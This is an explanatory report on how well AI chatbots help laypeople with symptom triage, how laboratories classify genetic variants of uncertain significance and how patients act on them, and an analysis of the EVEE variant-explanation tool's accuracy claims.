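Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, report that the AI did not significantly improve people's choices of next step. About 60% of the control group's choices were correct, and even with the dermatologists' lists in place of the AI's, the figure rose only to 63.5%. People using the AI were also slightly more likely than the control group to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% against 27%).

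Sayres and Liu suggest that one reason is that dermatologists had written the app's information about each condition in general, without reference to how severe the user's case was. Someone can know the name of their rash without knowing whether it can wait. The control group's results are consistent with this, since people chose the right step far more often than they could name the condition. In the Oxford trial, too, the control group named more conditions than the chatbot users but did not choose better care.

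### Old models and invented patients

These trials can be criticized for testing outdated models on people who were not ill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Riddle that the Oxford trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. The spokesperson also said that another test, of ChatGPT Health, did not represent the way people use the product.

That test came from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and involved no lay users. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised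 waiting. A reader who checked that explanation would have found it sound. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a shift toward less urgent advice by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*.

OpenAI's complaint about this test has some merit. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 52% comes from only four scenarios. Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Of the 64 answers, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those concerned asthma. The test also required the model to answer with a single letter and did not allow it to ask questions.

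Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the original scenarios on six newer models, but not on ChatGPT Health. In the original format, 17% of the answers to the four emergencies were not urgent enough. When the team rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, this rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages by choosing a lettered option. Every free reply counted as a failure recommended care within a day or two, and the replies the team examined mostly recommended being seen the same day. The scoring had no category for advice to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if the problem got worse.

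About 60% of the free replies made the advice depend on something the model did not know, such as whether the patient's glucose was above 250. A physician on the team rated most of a small sample as safe, and such replies are a reasonable start to a conversation. But they leave the final judgment to the user, who must take the measurement, understand it and act on it. The Oxford participants did badly at a simpler task of this kind, choosing among conditions the model had already named.

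Newer models would have had little room to improve on the Oxford results in identifying conditions, since the old models already named a relevant one 95% of the time. There was more room to improve on the choice of service, which the old models got right 56% of the time. On Mount Sinai's scenarios, the six newer models chose an acceptable level of urgency 82% of the time, but many of those scenarios allowed two answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Current chatbots probably give better advice about where to go. They may also ask better questions and present their answers more clearly, but only a trial with users can show whether that leads to better decisions.

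Simulated users are a poor substitute for human participants. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the humans' scores. The models' scores on medical exam questions were also misleading. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

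A larger trial in China also used invented patients. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists 6,360 participants and completion in July 2025. According to Syfrah, which reproduces trial records, participants wrote down a diagnosis and a level of care, consulted either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and then revised their answers. Unlike the Oxford design, this method can show how often a chatbot turns a right decision into a wrong one.

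### People with their own symptoms and results

Google researchers ran a much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), with people describing their own symptoms. They offered a chatbot to Fitbit users in the United States, and 13,917 people completed a conversation. The team randomly assigned them to five versions. One resembled an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, either by asking the questions doctors learn to ask or by choosing their own questions.

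The versions that led the interview had 27.57% higher accuracy on average than the one that let the user lead. The chatbot's top five diagnoses included the correct one 77.5% of the time when it used the doctors' questions and 72.1% when it used its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same transcripts and made their own lists were less accurate than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions.

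This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users fail to mention. However, only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to check against, and some had lived with a chronic illness for years and may have known what to say. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. More importantly, the study scored the chatbot's list, not the user's decision. By the Oxford figures, a perfect interview could recover the 26 points lost in conversation, but not the larger loss that came afterward.

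A smaller Google study, described by Sayres and Liu, followed 110 people who used a skin app on their own conditions and saw a clinician immediately afterward, so none had to act on the app's answer alone. Participants became better at naming their condition, though most still could not, and the clinicians called the app helpful 92% of the time.

Unlike people who ask about symptoms, people who ask about a test result can paste in the whole report. The model then gets the findings intact, though people may still leave out their history or medication. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomized trial, people understood an AI-simplified report of a brain scan better than the radiologist's original. The trial measured understanding and anxiety, not decisions about care. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based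 simplification* warns that simplified reports may convey diagnostic uncertainty poorly. This matters for a report of a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), where the uncertainty is the main finding.

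## Uncertain genetic variants before AI: hereditary breast cancer testing

Patients and doctors were misreading uncertain genetic results well before chatbots could explain them, and hereditary breast cancer testing is a well-studied example. The genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 carry instructions for proteins that help repair DNA. A pathogenic variant in either greatly raises a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and can be a good reason to remove both breasts. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is not a good reason for that surgery, but a woman who has just learned that she has cancer may have only a few weeks to understand the difference.

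About a third of reports from multigene panels, which test many genes at once, include a VUS, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). Most VUS are missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 4,000 disease genes, more than 90% of the missense variants on record are VUS.

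### How a laboratory classifies a variant

Most laboratories follow a 2015 guideline from two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). It uses 28 criteria to sort variants into the five classes, from pathogenic through VUS to benign. Each criterion has a code that gives its direction and strength. PM2, for example, is the second of the moderate criteria for calling a variant pathogenic. These are some of the main ones, with their original strengths:

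| Evidence | Code | Strength | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variant should destroy the protein, in a gene where that causes disease | PVS1 | Very strong | 8 |
| Laboratory tests show that the variant damages the protein's function | PS3 | Strong | 4 |
| The variant is absent or extremely rare in population databases | PM2 | Moderate | 2 |
| A patient with a recessive disease has a pathogenic variant on the other copy of the gene | PM3 | Moderate | 2 |
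| Relatives with the disease also have the variant | PP1 | Supporting | 1 |
| Computer models predict harm | PP3 | Supporting | 1 |

PM3 applies to conditions that require two faulty copies of a gene, such as hearing loss caused by STRC. But one faulty copy of BRCA1 or BRCA2 is enough to raise cancer risk.

The guideline uses "likely" to mean more than 90% certain. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* reports that the guideline's committee called this definition "common, albeit arbitrary". It also cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes, but only 36% applied the criteria exactly as written.

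The points in the table came after the 2015 guideline, which had rules for combining criteria. *Likely Pathogenic/Pathogenic Variants in the Spliceosome Complex Genes* lists four combinations that make a variant likely pathogenic: three moderate criteria, one strong and one moderate, two moderate and two supporting, or one moderate and four supporting. With 1 point for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate and 4 for strong, each combination adds up to 6. Teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026) start likely pathogenic at 6 points and pathogenic at 10, with 0 to 5 for a VUS. Evidence that a variant is harmless subtracts points. The two systems sometimes give different results. *Exploring TTN variants as genetic insights into cardiomyopathy pathogenesis* shows that two strong criteria were enough for "pathogenic" under the old rules, but they total 8 points, which is only likely pathogenic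 under the new ones.

Points are a shorthand for odds. According to a talk by Laner (2026), supporting evidence multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by 2.08, moderate evidence by 4.33, strong by 18.7 and very strong by 350. Each number is the square of the one before, so every point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. Tavtigian and coworkers, who worked out this scheme in 2018, assumed a 10% chance of harm before any evidence, or odds of 1 to 9. After *n* points, the odds are therefore 2.08ⁿ/9, which gives these probabilities:

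| Points | Class | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pathogenic | 99% |
| 6 | Likely pathogenic | 90% |
| 5 | VUS | 81% |
| 3 | VUS | 50% |
| 0 | VUS | 10% |
| −1 | Likely benign | 5% |

These are probabilities that the variant can cause disease, not that the person will get it. The VUS class is very wide and includes variants with no evidence at all, which score 0.

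A mechanistic explanation earns little in this system. Suppose a woman has a missense variant in BRCA2 that no population database contains (2 points) and that a computer model predicts to be harmful (1 point), perhaps because it removes a charge the protein needs. With 3 points, the variant is as likely to be harmful as not. If a laboratory test then shows that the protein fails, the total rises to 7 and the variant becomes likely pathogenic. If the test shows that the protein works normally, strong evidence of harmlessness takes off 4 points, and the variant becomes likely benign. The sentence about the charge could be true either way. (The real weights differ somewhat, because an expert panel refines the general rules for BRCA1 and BRCA2, as *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing* describes.)

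A pathogenicity score is also only one piece of evidence, and the same score can mean different things in different genes. Tejura and colleagues found that REVEL, a widely used model, tends to give high scores to variants in MSH2, a gene involved in hereditary bowel cancer. Some harmless MSH2 variants therefore received points toward a "pathogenic" classification when the cutoffs were set for the whole genome. Cutoffs fitted to MSH2 prevented this. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which cutoff applies.

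### The revised guideline and the three kinds of VUS

The professional bodies are revising the guideline. The new version, SVC v4.0, keeps the five classes and adds a points system, according to an ACMG conference program (2025). According to the Mayo Clinic slides, the points system was expected to become official by 2026, but the standard was still a draft when ClinGen, a consortium that curates evidence on genes and variants, began a third round of testing. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists the start of that round under July. A notice on ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* warns against clinical use.

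The most important change for patients is the split of the VUS class into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high. Some laboratories already use subclasses with their own definitions, and the new standard will set common point ranges. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, gives examples of VUS-low with 0 to 1 points and of VUS-high with 4 to 5, which leaves 2 and 3 for VUS-mid. By the formula above, VUS-low corresponds to a probability of roughly 10% to 19% and VUS-high to 68% to 81%, so a patient would learn a good deal from knowing which subclass they had.

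In the same pilot, experts from clinical laboratories classified 30 variants from identical evidence, with about 26 classifications per variant. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. Agreement was weaker for a few unusual variants, including a deletion that the organizers expected to be likely pathogenic. For that deletion, 16 classifications matched the expected class and 10 fell in the VUS range. The class a patient's variant receives can therefore depend on who scores it, even when the evidence and rules are the same.

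Computer predictions may count for more in the new version of the rules. In the pilot, the organizers expected one missense variant with "predict data only" to reach 8 points, and all 25 classifications of it were likely pathogenic. The experts were less comfortable when a prediction supplied the single point needed to call a variant likely benign, and 42% of them disagreed with that class although they had applied the rules correctly.

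### Surgery after an uncertain result

The best-known evidence on what follows a VUS comes from *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making* (Kurian, Li and colleagues, 2017). The researchers surveyed women in Georgia and Los Angeles County about two months after surgery for early breast cancer. Of the 2,502 women who replied, the analysis covered 666 who reported a genetic test, of whom 9% reported a VUS and 7% a mutation that raises cancer risk. The researchers estimated how likely a typical patient (white, over 50 and privately insured) was to have had both breasts removed. They counted a woman as higher-risk if her age, tumor, ancestry or family history met the guidelines for testing.

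| Test result | Higher-risk women | Average-risk women |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic mutation | 80% | 85% |
| VUS | 43% | 51% |
| No mutation | 34% | 42% |

In a study by Kurian and colleagues, 51% of women with cancer in one breast and a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) chose to have both breasts removed, as did 42% of similar women whose test found nothing. The surgery gives most women with cancer in one breast no survival advantage, although the rare carriers of pathogenic variants may benefit. Kurian and colleagues therefore took the 51% as a sign that patients had not understood their results. However, the VUS can account for at most the 9-point difference between the groups, and that difference is imprecise because only about 60 of the women had a VUS.

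The survey may also have missed the worst misunderstandings because it relied on patients' own accounts of their results. A woman who took her VUS for a harmful mutation could have been counted in the top row of the table.

Kurian and colleagues also heard from 377 of the women's surgeons. Among those who had seen 20 or fewer new breast cancer patients in the past year, half said they managed a patient with a BRCA VUS in the same way as one with a pathogenic BRCA mutation, compared with 24% of those who had seen more than 50. Fewer than half of surgeons offered breast-conserving surgery to any mutation carriers, so managing a VUS in the same way could well mean steering the patient toward mastectomy. This goes against guidelines. In Stanford Medicine's *Misunderstanding genetic test results may increase double mastectomies* (2017), Kurian says that patients with a VUS "should be counseled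 similarly to a patient whose genetic test is normal".

Many patients had no specialist to correct a surgeon's mistake. 57% of higher-risk women and 42% of average-risk women had discussed their results with a genetic counselor and no other professional. Another 7% to 10% had discussed them with several kinds of professional.

Later studies disagree about whether a VUS leads to more surgery. In *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 326 patients at a South Florida center who could have had a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and some surrounding tissue. Of the 91 women with a VUS, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of the 235 (15%) with a negative result. After adjustment for age, cancer stage and other factors, the odds of having a double mastectomy rather than a lumpectomy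 were 2.2 times as high for women with a VUS (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4).

Only 8 of those 23 women had a VUS in a gene known to raise breast cancer risk, and 7 of the 8 had a family history of breast cancer. By subtraction, the other 15 had a VUS in a gene with no established link to the disease. Double mastectomy was thus nearly as common among all women with such a VUS (15 of 63) as among those with a VUS in a known risk gene (8 of 28). The word "variant" alone may have alarmed these women, or they may have differed from the women with negative results in ways the records did not capture. The numbers are small, and Nunez and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating.

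They also cite two analyses by Kurian's group in which women with a VUS were no more likely to have double mastectomies than women with negative results. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* reviews studies on both sides and suggests that counseling and access to genetic expertise explain the disagreement. This fits with evidence cited in *Occurrence of variants of unknown clinical significance in genetic testing* that patients who receive genetic counseling don't have excessive surgery after a VUS, though they find the result less reassuring than a negative one.

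Counseling does not work for everyone. *Prophylactic and Therapeutic Breast Conservation in BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers* describes an early study with three women who learned of a VUS soon after being diagnosed with breast cancer. One chose a preventive mastectomy even though her counselors had told her the result was uninformative. Her stated reasons included fear of cancer and the uncertainty of the result.

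A mastectomy after a VUS is not always a mistake, because a strong family history can justify surgery whatever the genetic test shows. In *Clinical Decision-Making in Patients with Variant of Uncertain Significance* (2017), people with a BRCA VUS and cancer chose much the same surgery as average-risk patients. Those without cancer had high rates of preventive mastectomy, but the surgery was associated with having an affected parent, sibling or child and with a high score on a general risk calculator. Overall, the evidence that many surgeons misread a VUS is stronger than the evidence that a VUS causes unnecessary operations.

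### When the classification changes

Most VUS that change class turn out to be harmless. Mighton and colleagues put the share that move toward benign at 75% to 95%. Nunez and colleagues cite a large study of cancer genes in which 88.7% moved toward benign and 11.3% toward pathogenic. Nunez and colleagues apply these figures to everyone with a VUS, but the figures can only describe variants that changed class, because they add up to 100%.

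Many uncertain variants are not reclassified for years, if ever. Laboratories had reclassified the variants of 21 of the 97 BRCA patients in *Clinical Decision-Making in Patients with Variant of Uncertain Significance*, about 20 (95%) as benign and one (5%) as harmful. The other 76 patients still had uncertain results.

It would be wrong to tell those 76 people that their variants are 95% likely to be benign. Laboratories reclassify variants when new evidence arrives, and harmless variants probably gather evidence faster because they keep turning up in healthy people. A variant's subclass is a better guide. *Not “just a VUS”*, a 2026 commentary, cites a study in which variants in the lowest VUS subclass never moved up to likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

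Laboratory experiments could resolve many of the remaining variants much faster. Tejura and colleagues used methods that make thousands of variants of a gene at once and measure what each does to a protein or to a cell's survival. They combined these measurements with computer predictions for 40 genes. The combined evidence was enough to classify 12,135 of 16,115 VUS (75%), and the resulting classifications differed from established ones for fewer than 1% of known variants. But the 40 genes are only about 1% of the genes that matter in the clinic.

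Many studies have found more VUS among people whose ancestry is underrepresented in genetic research. Part of the reason is the criterion for rarity. A harmless variant may be common in a population, but databases cannot show this until researchers sample that population. Mighton and colleagues add that these groups receive fewer clear diagnoses because less is known about which variants cause disease in them. Laboratory measurements help because they do not depend on who has been in a database.

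Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine* describes a study of 5,158 patients at two Seattle genetics clinics between 2015 and 2024. The ratio of variants of uncertain significance to diagnostic variants differed threefold by self-reported race and more than fourteenfold by the reason for testing, so the choice of test matters as well as ancestry.

The same study found that patients are not always told when a variant is reclassified. In 26 cases, a laboratory had changed a variant's class in ClinVar, the public archive of variant classifications, without telling the patient or the doctor. At least 1.6% of the classifications in use in patients' records were out of date. These numbers are fairly small, but the consequences for one of those 26 people could be serious. Under ACMG policy, the laboratory, the healthcare provider and the patient share responsibility for recontact. Andrew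 Stergachis, who led the study, objects that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility", and patients can hardly share responsibility for following up on a change they do not know about.

Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to update their reports, giving first priority to reversals of a pathogenic or benign classification and second priority to VUS that become pathogenic or benign. They consider changes between "likely pathogenic" and "pathogenic" less urgent.

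### How to tell someone about a VUS

Recontacting patients when their results change class may not be enough to keep them informed. *The relationship between uncertainty and trust in genomic medicine and research* (Cannizzo, Newett and colleagues, 2026) summarizes interviews with patients whose hereditary cancer results had changed class. Most expressed no distress about the change, and only a minority trusted medical genetics less, but their recall of the new interpretation was limited even though all of them had been recontacted. In another set of interviews, people looking for research that might resolve their VUS had a mixed understanding of the result, and some had come to distrust their providers.

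Doctors generally agree on the message. The result doesn't show whether the variant raises risk, and it should not change anyone's care by itself. Screening and surgery should depend on personal and family history. The class may change, so the patient needs to know who will contact them and how to ask. A report along these lines might read (the wording is invented):

> The laboratory found a change in your BRCA2 gene. Current evidence does not show whether this change raises the risk of cancer. Please do not make decisions about surgery because of it. Your doctor will recommend screening based on your health and your family's history of cancer. This result may change if the laboratory learns more, so please check with the clinic once a year.

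The third sentence is probably the most useful, because it prevents the mistake that half of the low-volume surgeons seem to have made. The fourth prevents the opposite mistake. A woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer may need extra screening, and she could miss it if she remembers only that her test was "like a normal result".

Small differences in wording can change the message. The questionnaire that Kurian and colleagues sent to patients described a VUS as a mutation, but "not one that is known to increase the risk" of breast cancer. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that scientists have shown the variant to be safe, and another could notice only the word "mutation" and assume the variant is harmful.

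There is little evidence on which wording works best. Of the 26 studies that Cannizzo and colleagues reviewed, only six were experiments. In one, adults recruited online read one of ten scenarios in which a professional explained a VUS in the context of colon cancer. Participants gave genetic counselors more authority than cancer doctors, and they gave the least to a professional who made the wrong recommendation. When the recommendation was correct, it made no difference whether the professional advised acting or not acting. These results are more encouraging than those of Shekar and colleagues, whose participants were nearly as willing to follow an AI's inaccurate medical answers as its accurate ones. But the VUS experiment measured how people regarded the professional, which doesn't show whether they understood the result.

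In another of the experiments, former genetic counseling clients watched a video of a consultation about a multigene panel. The effect of discussing uncertainty depended mainly on viewers' own traits, such as how anxious they tended to be and how well they tolerated uncertainty, so a single wording is unlikely to suit everyone. One of the reviews covered by Cannizzo and colleagues recommends telling patients before the test that an uncertain result is possible, which may also help some of them cope better.

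Subclasses could make the message more precise. Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend that laboratories print them on reports with an explanation, and more than 60% of 828 survey respondents, mostly clinicians and laboratory staff, supported this. But the survey measured professionals' preferences, and a patient might easily take the label "VUS-high" to mean a high risk of cancer.

### Whether to report a VUS at all

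Because people often misread VUS, laboratories could leave them out of their reports. Mighton and colleagues, writing for ACMG, recommend this in some situations. They say a laboratory should report a VUS if the patient has symptoms that the gene could explain, but generally not if the person is healthy and has no relevant family history.

This distinction exists because the same evidence means less in a healthy person. By the earlier formula, 3 points raise the probability that a variant is harmful from 10% to 50%. If the starting probability is 1%, they raise it to only about 8%. Such a variant will probably turn out to be benign, so reporting it would mostly cause worry, follow-up work and possibly wrong treatment.

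The main argument for reporting a VUS is that it often can't be resolved otherwise. Of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, 78% were each submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have turned up in only one person. The missing evidence may exist only in that person's family. A clinic can test the parents to see whether the variant is new in the patient, or compare relatives with and without the disease, but only if it knows about the variant. *Not "just a VUS"* makes this case for people with rare diseases, who may miss a diagnosis if doctors dismiss every uncertain result.

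In the ACMG survey, patients and their advocates favored reporting VUS in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. The survey included only 36 patients and advocates, recruited through advocacy organizations, so their views may not represent those of most people who have a genetic test. Overall, most respondents opposed letting patients opt out of receiving VUS.

Breast cancer panels fit neither category neatly, because both cancer patients and healthy people worried about their risk take them. Mighton and colleagues suggest laboratories could offer two versions of the panel, with and without VUS. They also suggest leaving VUS-low results out of most hereditary cancer reports, which one laboratory already does.

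That compromise would remove many alarming results of little value, but a variant can be VUS-low either because the evidence for and against harm roughly cancels out or because there is almost no evidence. The second is more likely for people from understudied populations, and if the variant is left out of the report, their families will not be asked for evidence that could show whether it is harmful. Mighton and colleagues want laboratories to submit unreported variants to ClinVar anyway, so that laboratories can at least learn when others have seen the same variant.

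## EVEE: a tool that writes a mechanism for 4.2 million variants

The ClinVar archive records the class of a variant but rarely gives a readable account of what the variant does in the body. Since April 2026, a free website called the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE) has generated such an account for any variant in the archive. It comes from the Mayo Clinic and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and covers 4.2 million variants, roughly 2 million of them VUS. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the explanations as hypotheses. But they give someone with a VUS a specific way the variant might cause disease, which the laboratory's report leaves out.

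### From a DNA sequence to a paragraph

STRC Wiki's *EVEE (Evo Variant Effect Explorer)*, a page of notes by the father of a child with hearing loss, records EVEE's output for two variants in STRC, a gene needed for hearing. The variants are two letters apart. One is a nonsense variant, which puts a premature stop signal in the gene's instructions, and ClinVar lists it as pathogenic. The other is a missense VUS.

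EVEE starts with Evo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Its training data came from all domains of life but included no human genetic variation. For each position in a DNA sequence, Evo 2 produces an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents that position in its context. EVEE runs Evo 2 on the sequence with and without the variant, then compares the embeddings.

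EVEE turns this comparison into a pathogenicity score with a probe, a small classifier trained on another model's internal numbers while that model stays fixed. The probe learned from variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or benign. It uses the covariance of the numbers, a measure of how they rise and fall together, because averaging them over the whole sequence would blur which features occur together. The probe scored the nonsense variant 100% and the VUS 20%.

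More probes then estimate what the variant disrupts across 325 biological annotations, such as splice sites, the parts of a protein and the way cells package DNA. EVEE applies each probe to both sequences and subtracts one estimate from the other. Glama's *get_variant_disruptions*, a page in a directory of chatbot add-ons, shows that the software for querying EVEE discards changes smaller than 0.001 and ranks the rest by size. Goodfire calls the result a disruption profile. For the nonsense variant, the estimate fell by 0.62 for a splice acceptor, which marks where the cell rejoins a gene's message after cutting out a stretch that doesn't code for protein.

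Finally, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses the profile, the score and background on the variant and its gene to write an explanation. Its explanation of the nonsense variant correctly named DFNB16, the form of hearing loss that STRC variants cause.

The example is too weak to support STRC Wiki's conclusion that the model "clearly understands STRC biology". None of the 13 annotation categories contains diseases, so the name DFNB16 must have come from the background data or from Claude's general knowledge. A premature stop is also very strong evidence of harm under the ordinary classification rules, even without Evo 2. The drop in the splice estimate suggests a different mechanism. One variant can both stop a protein early and disrupt splicing, but showing whether this one does would require a test of the patient's RNA, the working copy of the gene.

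### What an AUROC of 0.997 measures

In *EVEE*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter ClinVar variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which the probe was not trained on. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. At 0.997, the score puts the pathogenic and benign variants in the wrong order in 3 of every 1,000 pairs.

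AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the variants. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't show that 80% of variants with a score of 80% are pathogenic. Precision, the share of "pathogenic" calls that are right, depends heavily on how common pathogenic variants are, but AUROC doesn't reflect this. *Evo 2 Predicts Cardiomyopathy-Associated Variants and Elucidates Their Underlying Mechanisms* reports an AUROC of 0.983 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.915. The second figure is closer to what a patient wants to know because it is based partly on precision.

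A pooled AUROC can also benefit from easy comparisons between different types of variant. In an invented example, 80% of pathogenic variants and 2% of benign ones cut the protein short. A classifier that used only this fact would have an AUROC of 0.89, yet it could not tell one missense variant from another. EVEE does much more than such a classifier, since Goodfire reports that it outperformed older tools across types of variant. But most VUS are missense variants, and Evo 2 has benefited from easy comparisons elsewhere. For a test on farm animals, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports an AUROC of 0.921 overall and 0.844 when the researchers compared only variants of the same type.

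### How many "pathogenic" calls would be wrong

Estimating an error rate from the AUROC requires a further assumption. If the scores of pathogenic and benign variants formed two bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUROC of 0.997 and a cutoff midway between the curves would catch about 97% of pathogenic variants (its sensitivity) and clear about 97% of benign ones (its specificity).

Suppose a tool achieves these rates on VUS, and 10% of VUS are pathogenic. Among 1,000 VUS, it would flag 97 of the 100 pathogenic variants and 27 of the 900 benign ones, so 27 of its 124 "pathogenic" calls, or 22%, would be wrong. Among 2 million VUS, about 54,000 benign variants would receive a "pathogenic" call. The "benign" calls would be much more reliable, with 3 of 876 wrong.

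By this calculation, a "pathogenic" call raises the chance that a variant is harmful from 10% to 78%. "Likely pathogenic" requires 90%, so the variant would still be a VUS. Sensitivity and specificity would both have to be nearly 99% for the call alone to raise the chance to 90%.

A less accurate tool does much worse. MAPS, a related Goodfire tool, scores missense variants using a model of proteins. According to ching-goodfire, in *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, it called 8.67% of benign variants pathogenic at a cutoff of 0.5 and missed 14.63% of pathogenic ones. ching-goodfire, a researcher at the company, calls MAPS "a ranking tool, not a clinical classifier". The table shows the share of "pathogenic" calls that would be wrong at each tool's error rates:

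| Share of variants truly pathogenic | 97% sensitivity and specificity | MAPS error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 22% | 48% |
| 5% | 37% | 66% |

Nearly half of the variants in the MAPS test were pathogenic, so the tool was wrong in only about 10% of its "pathogenic" calls. If 10% of VUS are pathogenic, the tool would be wrong in nearly half of its "pathogenic" calls on them, even with the same AUROC.

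### From settled variants to uncertain ones

These calculations assume that a tool performs as well on VUS as on variants that laboratories have classified. It probably performs worse. VUS are the variants left over after laboratories have classified those with strong evidence, which tend to be the clear cases, such as variants that destroy a protein or turn up often in healthy people.

The ClinVar labels may also already reflect computer predictions. Laboratories count a predictor's score as evidence, and Pejaver (2022) describes a standard for converting the scores of thirteen missense tools into evidence of different strengths. If a high score from the predictor REVEL helped a laboratory classify a variant as "likely pathogenic", EVEE's agreement with that label is partly agreement with REVEL. Although Evo 2 was not trained on human variants, the probe was trained on ClinVar's labels.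 Evo 2 and the older predictors also both reflect which stretches of DNA evolution has preserved.

Switzerland Omics (2026) raises the same concern about ClinVar tests of a rival to EVEE. The effect is probably small for most existing labels because the original guideline gave predictions little weight, but it could grow under the draft revision.

Laboratory experiments avoid most of this circularity. Pearce and colleagues report that the probe's performance carried over to experiments that measured the effects of many variants in BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than laboratories' habits. However, all four genes are heavily studied, and performance can vary widely between genes. MAPS had a median AUROC of 0.966 within individual proteins, but its AUROC was below 0.8 for 19 of the 161 proteins. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide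 data masks heterogeneous performance* found a similar problem in the predictors REVEL and BayesDel. Roughly a fifth of the missense VUS it examined had scores in ranges where the predictors seemed to make too many mistakes for that gene.

Variants in unfamiliar genes are particularly hard to classify. Some genes have far more pathogenic variants than others, so a classifier can score well just by recognizing the gene. Goodfire's researchers guard against this by not splitting related sequences between the training and test sets. When they nearly quadrupled the training data for MAPS, its accuracy rose on protein families it had trained on but hardly changed on new ones.

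In an earlier Goodfire test on 9,841 missense variants from 60 genes, the older tools AlphaMissense and REVEL outperformed every newly trained probe, including those that used Evo 2. The older tools may have had an advantage because they could have learned from some of the test variants, and EVEE's probe was trained on far more data than the probes in that test. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that EVEE's lead on all ClinVar variants extends to missense VUS.

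Independent researchers have tested Evo 2 without EVEE's trained probe. *Beyond the Black Box* compared predictors on ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood vessel disorder. On the 39 variants that all the tools could score, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.708 and AlphaMissense 0.935. Only 11 of these variants were benign, so the figures are imprecise. In *Benchmarking DNA Foundation Models*, Mathur and Sachidanandam found that Evo 2 handled some short-range signals in DNA poorly and that its output shifted with changes in the surrounding sequence that should make no biological difference. They doubt that such models are ready for clinical use. A probe trained on labeled variants may correct some of these errors, so neither study shows how well EVEE performs.

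A single EVEE prediction is hard to check, as its score for the STRC VUS shows. STRC Wiki calls that variant "genuinely benign-leaning", partly because the ten variants EVEE lists as most similar scored between 2% and 13%. But all ten are VUS too, so their scores come from the same probe and don't independently confirm the prediction. The other predictors' scores may not be independent either, because EVEE supplies its own estimates of scores from tools such as REVEL and AlphaMissense alongside any published ones, according to Glama's *EVEE MCP Server*.

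A fairer test would use variants whose classes nobody knew when the tool made its predictions. Rastogi, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe an ongoing competition that scores predictors on missense variants added to disease databases after the entry deadline. Researchers could test EVEE the same way by comparing its April 2026 scores with later reclassifications of VUS. Laboratories would have to reclassify the variants without using EVEE, and the test would cover only variants with new evidence.

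### What the language model adds

Goodfire evaluated the written explanations separately, on 154 variants with at least three of ClinVar's four review stars. A language model graded each explanation on its coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. The average was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 when the writing model received only basic data about the variant. So the disruption profiles improved the explanations, but the writing model could produce a passable mechanism without any information from Evo 2.

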